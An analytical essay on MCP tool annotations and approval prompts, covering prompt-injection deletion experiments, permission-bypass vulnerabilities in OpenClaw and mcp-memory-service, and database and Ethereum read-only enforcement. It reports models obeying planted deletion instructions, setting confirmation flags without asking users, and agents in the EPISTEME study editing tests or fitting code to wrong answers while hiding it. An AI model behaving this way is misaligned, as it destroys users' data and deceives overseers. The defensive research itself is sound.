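Yao and colleagues also ran some of these hosts against a small test server that kept notes in memory. One version of the server marked its `delete_note` tool as destructive but had no other safeguard. Another refused to delete unless the call included `confirm=true`. A third used elicitation to ask the user and refused to delete if nobody could answer.

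The first test gave each host a simple request to delete one note. Opencode (a coding agent) and four SDKs deleted the note without an approval prompt on the version with only the hint. Crush and Codex CLI showed an approval dialog before the call reached the server, and cancelling the dialog kept the note. When Codex CLI ran with no user present, it refused the call.

In the second experiment, the user asked the agent to list the notes and delete one old draft. The listing tool was correctly declared read-only, but the text it returned ended with a planted instruction to delete a second note that the user hadn't mentioned. The instruction came in four styles, such as a message from the notes' owner or an error from the tool. Five low-cost models each did 240 runs, split evenly across the four SDKs, the four styles and three set-ups. The first set-up used the server with only the hint. The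 other two used the server with the confirmation flag, and the planted text mentioned the flag in only one of them.

| Model | Runs (of 240) in which the second note was deleted |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 215 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 153 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 101 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 |

Four of the five models carried out the planted deletion, in 479 of their 960 runs (50%). This average is not very informative because it depends on which models are included. Without GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024, the rate falls to 37% (264 of 720 runs). Stronger models might resist more often. The choice of SDK made little difference, with 105 to 126 deletions in 240 runs on each.

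On the server with only the hint, all 180 of the models' deletion attempts succeeded. The hint was correct, but none of the four SDKs used it.

The confirmation flag was only slightly better. When the planted text didn't mention the flag, the models supplied it themselves, and 127 of 169 attempts succeeded. When the text did mention it, 172 of 175 succeeded. DeepSeek's model never deleted the second note, but in 135 of 160 runs it set `confirm=true` on its first call to delete the note the user had asked it to delete, before the server had requested confirmation and without checking with the user. A supplier may describe such a tool as requiring confirmation, but a safeguard shouldn't assume that the confirmation comes from a person.

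### If every host followed the defaults

Yao and colleagues checked whether anyone would have to approve a call to each of the 269 destructive tools in each host. They then recalculated the result for three changes. The table gives their figures for the 25 applications. Its last column covers tools that the program had flagged as possibly destructive but were not.

| Change | Destructive: runs unapproved | Destructive: server refuses | Not destructive: user is asked |
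|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the tool is annotated read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Destructive tools refuse unless a person answers | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying elicitation barely helps, because so few servers use it. Making every destructive tool fail closed would stop the unapproved calls but make most destructive tools unusable in most applications. In 14.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts, the server would refuse a call that the user had approved in the host's prompt, because it couldn't detect the approval.

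Yao and colleagues suggest that a host could tell servers that it obtains human approval, so that servers would refuse only when nobody had been asked. This would also be a declaration, from host to server, and a carelessly built host could make it falsely. It would still be easier to trust than most hints, because the user chose the host and there are far fewer hosts than servers.

The third change, having the host follow the protocol's own defaults, would help the most. The share of unapproved pairs would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But among the flagged tools that aren't destructive, the share that prompt the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

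If your agent made 100 calls a day to such harmless tools, spread in the same proportions, you would see about 50 extra prompts, which would take about eight minutes at ten seconds each. That is worthwhile if the prompts prevent one four-hour loss a month, but only if you still read them properly by the fiftieth. The study measures whether a person has to decide, not whether people read the prompts. It also counts pairs of hosts and tools, not calls, so the number of prompts in a working day could be much higher or lower. Tools that only read data would also trigger prompts if their suppliers had left out the hints.

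Commercial products seem to do better than the open-source ones. When Yao and colleagues added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, the unapproved share fell from 60.7% to 47.5%, almost exactly what it would be if all seven asked before every destructive call. But they judged these seven from the vendors' documentation, without access to the code.

### One false label among ten tools

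The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools with false-safe hints, so even a host that follows the defaults runs them without asking.

The share is at least 10.6% when it includes the destructive tools that the program missed. The program had flagged only 54 of the 319 destructive tools in the fully checked repositories. This is a minimum because Yao and colleagues assumed that the tools the program never found have no annotations, so the host would prompt for them.

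An agent usually has several tools, and one false label may be enough. Suppose that it has ten destructive tools and that each independently has a 5.4% chance of a false-safe label. The chance that at least one has such a label is

1 − (1 − 0.054)¹⁰ ≈ 43%.

At 10.6%, it is about 67%.

But the labels are not independent. Developers nearly always annotate either all of a server's tools or none, as the random draw of local servers showed. Many also set the hints through a constant that several tools share, so one wrong constant mislabels them all. In the extreme case, where all ten tools come from one server and share one constant, the chance of a problem is only 5.4% or 10.6%, but when there is one, all ten tools run without asking. With five tools from each of two such servers, the chance is about 10% or 20%.

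The expected number of false labels is the same in every case, about one for every two agents at the lower rate and one per agent at the higher. Clustering changes how the errors are spread. A user with one large server is less likely to have any mislabelled tools than a user with many small servers, but could have a great many. Checking a few of the most powerful tools on each server is therefore worthwhile, since one false hint is a reason to distrust the others on that server.

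These figures assume honest suppliers.

### Approving calls on the server's word

A flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, shows what can go wrong if a supplier isn't honest. GitLab's *OpenClaw ACP client has permission auto-approval bypass via untrusted tool metadata* (27 February 2026) rates its severity 8.2 out of 10. The affected component used ACP, a different protocol from MCP, but like an MCP host it had to decide whether to ask the user before running an operation. It didn't ask if it classified the operation as a read, and a malicious or compromised tool could influence that classification.

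According to the security company Miggo, the component first checked a field named `kind`, which the server itself supplied. If the server left it out, the component looked for familiar words in the tool's name, so a tool called `fs_read_secrets` would count as a harmless read. The component also didn't limit which files such a tool could read. A malicious tool could request the user's private SSH key, and the component would approve the request without asking the user.

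OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.23, which ignores `kind`. It now approves a call automatically only if the tool is on a fixed list of OpenClaw's own core tools, and it automatically approves reads only within the current working directory. Neither GitLab nor Miggo reports that anyone exploited the flaw.

VS Code deliberately skips the prompt for tools marked read-only. OpenClaw's developers treated similar behaviour as a vulnerability and fixed it. VS Code's choice is defensible for a server on the user's own machine, because a malicious one can already run code there and gains little by falsely marking a tool read-only. The choice is harder to defend for a remote server, which receives only what the agent sends it. If the host skips the prompt, the server gets the call's arguments, which may include private data, and the user never sees them.

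### ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub

According to the vendors' documentation, their applications give the hints more influence than most open-source hosts do. ChatGPT's developer mode, which connects the model to any MCP server, asks for confirmation before write actions by default. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, ChatGPT respects `readOnlyHint` and treats any tool without it as a write action. A user can have ChatGPT remember an approval, but only for the rest of that conversation.

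Since June 2026, users have also been able to choose when connected apps ask for permission. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings: always ask, allow read actions, allow low-risk actions and allow all actions. Under "allow low-risk actions", ChatGPT may still ask about a riskier action or refuse it. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need more review include sending an email and making a purchase. Neither is necessarily destructive under MCP's wording, so ChatGPT doesn't rely only on the four hints to judge risk.

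OpenAI's *Reference*, a guide for developers, states that the hints "only influence" how ChatGPT or Codex frames a call to the user. That understates their role in Codex CLI, where they determine whether the user sees a prompt. OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* more accurately explains that the hints help both products choose suitable confirmation behaviour, and adds that they don't replace authorisation or confirmation in the server.

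OpenAI also defines the hints differently from the protocol. In OpenAI's reference guide, a read-only tool must not send data outside the conversation, and a destructive tool may delete or overwrite user data. OpenAI's guide to building servers instead calls a tool destructive if its outcome is irreversible or hard to reverse, which would include sending an email. The value a supplier sets for a tool could therefore depend on which guide it follows.

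OpenAI and Anthropic check the hints when a supplier applies to join their directories. OpenAI's *Plugins* requires a detailed justification for each of the three main hints and lists wrong or missing labels as a common cause of rejection. Anthropic's *What is MCP?* lists missing annotations as the top cause, at 30% of rejections. A missing hint is easy to detect automatically, but detecting a false one usually requires testing the tool.

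According to Anthropic's directory criteria, the hints determine automatic permissions in Claude. Read-only tools can run without confirmation of each call, while destructive tools always prompt the user. Anthropic also rejects any tool that combines safe and unsafe HTTP methods, such as a general `api_request` tool that takes the method as an argument. This is a good rule because the supplier has to split the tool and can then declare the reading half read-only without hiding the deletions.

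The hints get less review than a user might expect. Anthropic scans each submission automatically and by default lists it with a "Community" label. Reviewers test every tool only on servers that Anthropic selects for a "Verified" label, and tools run the same way under both labels. A false `readOnlyHint` on a Community server could therefore remove a prompt even though no reviewer had run the tool.

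A supplier can also change a tool after the review. Anthropic lets developers add, change or remove a listed server's tools by updating the server, without submitting it again. ChatGPT is stricter in company workspaces. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, it keeps a "frozen" copy of the tools and inputs an administrator approved. Later changes don't take effect until an administrator reviews and publishes them, and new actions are off by default. This second review would reveal a changed hint, but not a change to the code behind an unchanged hint.

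Anthropic warns in its Agent SDK guide that annotations are "metadata, not enforcement" and that a tool marked read-only can still write to disk. Developers can set a tool to always ask for approval, but in the SDK's automatic mode a classifier may approve some of these calls in the user's place unless the tool has `destructiveHint: true`. For this purpose the SDK treats an omitted hint as false, whereas MCP's default is true. A developer who omits the hint, relying on MCP's default, could therefore lose the approval prompt.

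Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, supports a safer kind of declaration. If a server sets the `anthropic/requiresUserInteraction` field on a tool, Claude Code won't approve calls to that tool based on the user's standing permission rules. In the mode that never prompts, it denies the calls. A host can honour this field from any supplier, since it only adds caution.

GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode that withholds the tools that write. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol Blog reported that about 17% of users had it on, and called it the closest existing equivalent to filtering tools by their hints. At the time, no MCP client offered such a filter or showed the hints in its approval prompts. The mode lets a user switch off every write tool at once, however the host handles prompts. But the user still relies on GitHub to have classified its tools correctly, unless the server's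 access token also lacks write permission.

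## Systems that enforce a read-only declaration

An access token without write permission protects a GitHub user even if GitHub has wrongly classified a tool as read-only, because GitHub's API refuses the write. Some other systems can enforce a read-only declaration while an operation runs. The PostgreSQL database enforces it partially for individual functions and more thoroughly for transactions. Ethereum, a blockchain that also runs programs, has an instruction that calls a program and makes every write fail during the call.

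Suppose an agent looks up customers' balances with a function called `get_balance`. Its developer declares it read-only, but each call also adds a row to a log table, recording which customer the agent asked about. The row may be harmless, but a system that lets a function declared read-only add a row would probably also let it delete one.

### PostgreSQL's function labels

PostgreSQL lets developers save functions in the database and use them in queries. PostgreSQL's *Function Optimization Information* describes a function as "just a black box" by default, because the database has very little information about its behaviour. Developers can describe that behaviour with a label.

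| Label | What the developer declares |
|---|---|
| `VOLATILE` (the default) | The function can do anything, including modify the database |
| `STABLE` | It doesn't modify the database, and the same arguments give the same result throughout one statement |
| `IMMUTABLE` | It doesn't modify the database, and the same arguments always give the same result |

PostgreSQL's *Function Volatility Categories* calls the label "a promise to the optimizer", the component that plans how to run each query. If a query calls a `STABLE` function several times with the same arguments, the optimizer can replace those calls with one. If the developer wrongly labels `get_balance` as `STABLE`, the log may therefore have fewer rows than the query has calls to the function.

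As in MCP, an omitted label counts as the most dangerous value. PostgreSQL both sets this default and acts on it, so application developers cannot forget to honour it. But the documentation advises developers to choose the strictest valid label because it makes queries faster. This gives them a reason to declare a function safe, just as an MCP supplier may do so to reduce prompts.

PostgreSQL partly enforces its `STABLE` and `IMMUTABLE` declarations. Since version 8.0, a function with either declaration, written in SQL or a procedural language, may contain no SQL command except `SELECT`. An error for breaking this rule may appear only when someone calls the function, as in an AWS example where PostgreSQL accepts the definition of an `IMMUTABLE` function that contains a command to create a table.

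If `get_balance` contains the command that adds the log row, its first call will fail in the same way, so the developer will probably find the mistake during testing, which is less likely with a wrong MCP hint.

If the developer moves the command into a second function, `write_log`, leaves that one `VOLATILE` and calls it from `get_balance` with a `SELECT`, PostgreSQL runs both functions and adds the row. The documentation describes the check as "not a completely bulletproof test" for this reason. A developer could easily do this by accident while moving logging code into a shared helper. PostgreSQL's check doesn't follow function calls at all, whereas DCIChecker followed a tool's calls three levels deep.

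The developer may not notice the row either. A `STABLE` function reads a snapshot taken at the start of the query, so if `get_balance` counted the log rows after calling `write_log`, the count would not include the new row.

The check also doesn't cover functions written in C, which can do almost anything the database server can. Installing one normally requires the database's highest permission, so the risk comes mainly from mistakes by people the organisation already trusts.

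### Read-only transactions

A transaction is a group of commands that a database applies together or not at all. Whoever starts a PostgreSQL transaction can make it read-only. PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* lists the commands that the database then refuses:

- `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE`, `MERGE` and `COPY FROM`, unless they write to a temporary table
- all `CREATE`, `ALTER` and `DROP` commands
- `COMMENT`, `GRANT`, `REVOKE` and `TRUNCATE`
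- `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` and `EXECUTE`, if they would run one of the others.

The function's label makes no difference in a read-only transaction. If an application calls `get_balance` in one, the `INSERT` in `write_log` fails, no matter how many function calls separate the two. The application gets an error instead of a balance, but its developer learns that the label was false without any data having changed.

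This protection depends on who writes the SQL. If the agent's tool accepts only a customer number and the tool's own code starts the transaction, the agent can't change the mode. If the tool accepts any SQL, the agent may be able to turn read-only mode off. postgresqlco.nf's *default_transaction_read_only* warns that the setting that makes new transactions read-only is "not really a security setting", because users can turn it off in their own sessions. Arye (2025), in *Read-only connection mode for AI workflows*, raised the same problem with PostgreSQL's developers and asked for a mode that the application sets when it connects and the AI can't unset.

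PostgreSQL's list also leaves several side effects possible:

- A session can write to its own temporary tables, which disappear when it ends.
- The list omits `VACUUM`, which reclaims space from deleted rows. Andrei Lepikhov noted in Arye's thread that it can change table pages and the system catalogue. The documentation accordingly warns that read-only mode "does not prevent all writes to disk".
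- It also omits `NOTIFY`, which sends a message to other programs connected to the database. One of them could respond by adding the log row from its own session.
- Some built-in functions act on the server itself. For example, `pg_terminate_backend()` ends another session.
- A query can read a table on a different server through a "foreign data wrapper". Fujii Masao pointed out in Hackorum's *pgsql* thread that this could start a login trigger on the other server, and that the trigger could write there.

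Google sells a version of PostgreSQL with a stricter read-only mode, which it recommends for sessions with MCP tools, among other uses. According to Google Cloud's *Create Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL read-only sessions*, the mode blocks `VACUUM`, `NOTIFY` and foreign data wrappers. It also blocks functions that users have written in a procedural language, so by default `get_balance` might not run. If an application sets the mode to "locked" as it connects, nobody can change it for the rest of the session.

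However, this mode relies on the developer's label for C functions. It blocks those labeled `VOLATILE` unless an administrator has allowed them, so a C function falsely labeled `STABLE` would get past that rule. The mode would probably still stop such a function from changing tables, because it also withholds the transaction IDs those changes need, but it might not stop the function from ending someone else's session.

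### Ethereum's STATICCALL

Ethereum programs, called contracts, store data on the blockchain and can call one another, often when the other contract's author is unknown. In Solidity, the main language for writing contracts, a developer can declare a function `view`, meaning that it doesn't modify the blockchain's state, including this data.

*New opcode STATICCALL* (Buterin and Reitwiessner, 2017) proposed an instruction to enforce read-only calls, because after an ordinary call to an unfamiliar contract, the caller can't assume anything about what has changed. A safeguard has the same problem with an unfamiliar tool. Ethereum adopted the instruction in its Byzantium upgrade, and Solidity has used it for `view` functions since version 0.5.0.

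Suppose a shop's contract asks a bank's contract for a balance, and `getBalance` secretly writes a log entry.

1. The shop's code declares the bank's `getBalance` as a `view` function, so the Solidity compiler translates the call into `STATICCALL`.
2. Ethereum sets a flag that marks the call as static, and copies the flag to any further calls that the bank's contract makes.
3. The bank's code tries to save the log entry.
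4. Ethereum throws an exception instead of saving it.
5. The shop's contract finds that the call has failed. The bank's data hasn't changed.

The shop doesn't have to trust the bank's developer, because the declaration that matters is in the shop's own code. Step 4 would be the same if the bank's developer had falsely labelled the function `view`, or had later replaced the bank's contract with one that writes.

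The bank also can't get around the rule by emitting an event, a record that programs outside the blockchain can watch for. Solidity counts an event as a state change, and a static call that tries to emit one fails. PostgreSQL leaves this route open with `NOTIFY`.

| Where `get_balance` arranges the log write | `STABLE` label | Read-only transaction | `STATICCALL` |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its own code | fails | fails | fails |
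| In a second function that it calls | succeeds | fails | fails |
| In an outside program that it notifies | can succeed | can succeed | fails |

Buterin and Reitwiessner could make the rule this complete because a contract has very few ways to change anything. They listed nine instructions that do so, plus ordinary calls that send money. A contract can't open a network connection or write a file, much as a Kubernetes CEL policy has no command for writing. An MCP server is an ordinary program that can affect the world in thousands of ways, so nobody could write such a short list for it.

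The protection is incomplete for libraries, which are code that several contracts share. A contract calls a library function with `DELEGATECALL`, which runs the library's code as if it were the contract's own, with access to the contract's data. Ethereum has no instruction that combines `DELEGATECALL` with `STATICCALL`, so a library's `view` functions have no run-time check of their own.

Solidity's *Contracts* argues that this gap shouldn't harm security, because the compiler usually knows the library's code and checks it. That is reasonable, but if someone deploys the contract with the address of a different library, the code that runs isn't the code the compiler checked. The gap closes whenever an outside contract reaches the library function through a static call, because the static flag then applies to the library's code too.

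Solidity also has a stricter declaration, `pure`, for functions that don't read or change the blockchain's data. Ethereum can't enforce the ban on reading while a contract runs. `STATICCALL` prevents changes but doesn't limit what a function reads, so it wouldn't stop a leak if the result were later sent elsewhere.

### A check on only one route

mcp-memory-service stores memories for AI applications. Clients can reach them through an ordinary web API or through MCP, using a token that lists the client's permissions, such as "read" or "write". NVD's *CVE-2026-49291 Detail* (2026), a June entry in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities, describes how clients with only the read permission could store and delete memories. OSV's *CVE-2026-49291* (2026) rates the severity at 8.1 out of 10.

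Corgea's *mcp-memory-service* contains the full advisory, which includes a test. Someone with a read-only token asks the web API to store a memory, and the server correctly refuses with a 403 error. When they send the same token to the MCP address with a call to `store_memory`, the server stores the memory. A call to `delete_memory` also works if the client knows the memory's identifier.

The server applied the same read-permission check to all MCP requests, then ran whichever tool the client named without checking whether that tool needed more permissions. The kubelet had a similar flaw in how it handled commands sent over WebSocket.

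A company could reasonably have given its agent a read-only token and then turned off confirmation prompts for this service. A planted instruction could then have made the agent delete its memories, or add false ones that influenced its later work, without asking anyone for confirmation.

Version 10.65.3 fixes the flaw. The advisory recommended checking the permission for each tool, which works until someone adds a tool or another route and forgets the check. Checking in the code that writes to storage would be safer, since every route has to use that code. Taking the required permission from the tool's `readOnlyHint` would save some work, but a wrong hint, like the one Akav Labs found on the Redis tool, would then let a read-only client write.

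Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) found that the reference MCP server for PostgreSQL, which Anthropic has since retired, had a flaw that let callers bypass its read-only mode. Forkast advises operators of another server, Postgres MCP Pro, not to rely on its "restricted mode" for SQL that an agent writes. It recommends connecting through a database login that lacks the dangerous permissions, so that the database itself enforces the limit.

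### Read-only credentials

In PostgreSQL, an administrator can create a login, called a role, that may only read certain tables. If the agent's tools connect through this role, the safeguard doesn't depend on a declaration from the tools' supplier. When `write_log` tries to add its row, the database refuses because the role may not write to the log table. It also refuses writes from a tool with a false `readOnlyHint` or no hint.

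Arye considered special roles cumbersome and wanted to reuse an existing role with a read-only connection. Eisentraut (2026), a PostgreSQL developer, objected that "Read-only mode is a transaction property, not an access control system", and wanted to improve the permissions system if it was insufficient. Andres Freund disagreed in Arye's thread, mostly because of a different use, in which an administrator preparing to shut down a server may want to stop all writes for a few minutes. Changing everyone's permissions for that would be unreasonable. Eisentraut's position is better for an agent, because the limit lasts as long as the agent does and the agent may write its own SQL. A message on pgsql-hackers, the developers' mailing list, also described per-user permissions as the right level of control for read-only sessions.

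The work also takes little time compared with the eight minutes a day that a user might spend on extra prompts if the host followed MCP's defaults. If a read-only role takes half an hour to create and all those prompts concern one database, the role saves time from the fourth day.

A read-only role can still cause a write inside the database, because PostgreSQL lets a function's owner set it to run with the owner's permissions instead of the caller's. If the developer has done this with `get_balance`, a call from a role that can't write to the log table will still add the row. A read-only transaction would block that write, because it applies regardless of whose permissions the function uses. If the agent manages to leave the transaction's read-only mode, the role's restrictions still apply, so it makes sense to use both.

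A read-only credential protects only the system that checks it. Suppose `get_balance` belongs to an outside supplier, and the user gives its server a read-only token for the company's accounts. The server can't change the accounts, but it can record every lookup in the supplier's own database, email someone or charge the user for the call. If the agent also has a tool that sends messages, a read-only database login doesn't restrict that tool.

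Leaking data is the main thing an attacker can still do with a read-only role. An agent that can read every customer's balance can send those balances out in the URL of a GET request. An administrator can reduce the loss by letting the role read only the tables that the task needs.

An agent that has to change something needs more than read-only credentials. It usually gets write permission for one table or one kind of record, which limits the damage a mistake can do but doesn't prevent mistakes within those limits.

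### Comparing a declaration with what happened

A safeguard can also let an operation run and then compare its effects with the declaration. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding agent that does this for its own commands. The model makes a new declaration for each command it issues, so the declaration does not come from a tool's supplier.

The agent's harness, the program that runs the model's commands, requires two extra arguments with each shell command. The first is one of seven fixed types. Three are read-only (gathering information, testing a hypothesis and verifying finished work), and the other four are setup, a lasting change, undoing an earlier change and cleanup. The second argument is a reason of at least 20 characters. If either argument is missing or invalid, the harness refuses the command and sends the model an explanation.

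For a command that passes this test, the harness:

1. records a fingerprint of every file in the project
2. runs the command
3. records the fingerprints again and saves the differences
4. compares the differences with the declared type
5. writes the declaration, the effects and any problems to a journal that the agent can't edit.

The harness records a contradiction in its journal if the model declares that it is gathering information but the command changes a file. It records a milder warning if the text of a command declared read-only contains something suspicious, such as `rm`, which deletes files. It also records any change to a file that the operator has marked as protected, whatever the model declared.

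Bobadilla and colleagues tested the system on 206 programming tasks from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass them only by cheating, and the honest response is to report the faulty test. They ran two models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, on every task, and 400 of the 412 runs finished. The agent cheated in 49 of these, either by changing the tests (16 runs) or by writing code to fit the tests' wrong answers (33 runs).

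| Outcome in the 49 cheating runs | Runs |
|---|---|
| A stated reason disclosed the cheating | 44 |
| The observed effects contradicted the declared type | 3 |
| Neither | 5 |

The journal exposed 90% of the cheating runs, and in all 44 of these the model's own stated reason revealed the cheating. One reason, for example, described replacing a formula with a table of expected values to pass the tests. Comparing declarations with effects caught only three runs, all of which the reasons had already revealed.

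The comparison did badly partly because the harness itself assigns the type "lasting change" when the agent edits a file with the harness's editing tool, so the model declares nothing that could be checked against the effects. All 33 runs that fitted code to the wrong answers used that tool. Bobadilla and colleagues suggest requiring a declared type for edits as well. This would probably help little with those runs, because the type describes whether something changed, not the purpose of the change, so "lasting change" is an honest label even for code that cheats.

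The 90% figure also depends on models explaining their cheating openly. A model could hide it by writing a bland reason, like those in the five runs where the journal didn't reveal the cheating. In three of those runs, the agent edited a test and gave a reason that only described the problem with the test. An attacker might also dictate the reason through prompt injection, just as planted text got models to supply `confirm=true`. Two people judged the reasons after the researchers had located the cheating commands. Without that help, a reviewer would have to find them among as many as 144 tool calls in a run. The study doesn't measure how many honest runs such a reviewer would wrongly suspect.

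Still, the method is better suited to catching false read-only declarations than to catching cheating. Suppose the model declares that it is gathering information, then runs a shell script called `get_balance` that appends a line to a log file in the project. The file comparison would find the change even if the write were buried several functions deep. The harness can also refuse a command declared read-only before it runs if its text looks like a write, but that check would miss this script, because the command that starts a script need not show that the script writes files.

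The experiment's sandbox blocked the network, so every lasting effect had to be in the files that the harness compared. With the network on, the script could send the log row to another company, and the harness would record no change. The file comparison is therefore complete evidence only because the sandbox was already enforcing a limit. The harness also detects a contradiction only after the command has run. A stricter harness could then stop the agent and restore the project's files, but it couldn't recall an email, reverse a payment or undo the disclosure of a password.

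For MCP, such a comparison is most promising before the agent does any real work. A company could run a server's supposedly read-only tools against a copy of its data, with no network access, and compare the copy before and after each call. A single change would prove a declaration false. Finding no changes is weaker evidence, because a tool may write only with certain arguments, and a dishonest supplier can make its tools avoid writing data during the trial. Even with an honest supplier and realistic calls, the company would need about 4,300 calls without a harmful change to be 95% confident that fewer than one call in 1,440 does harm, which is the break-even rate for a ten-second prompt.
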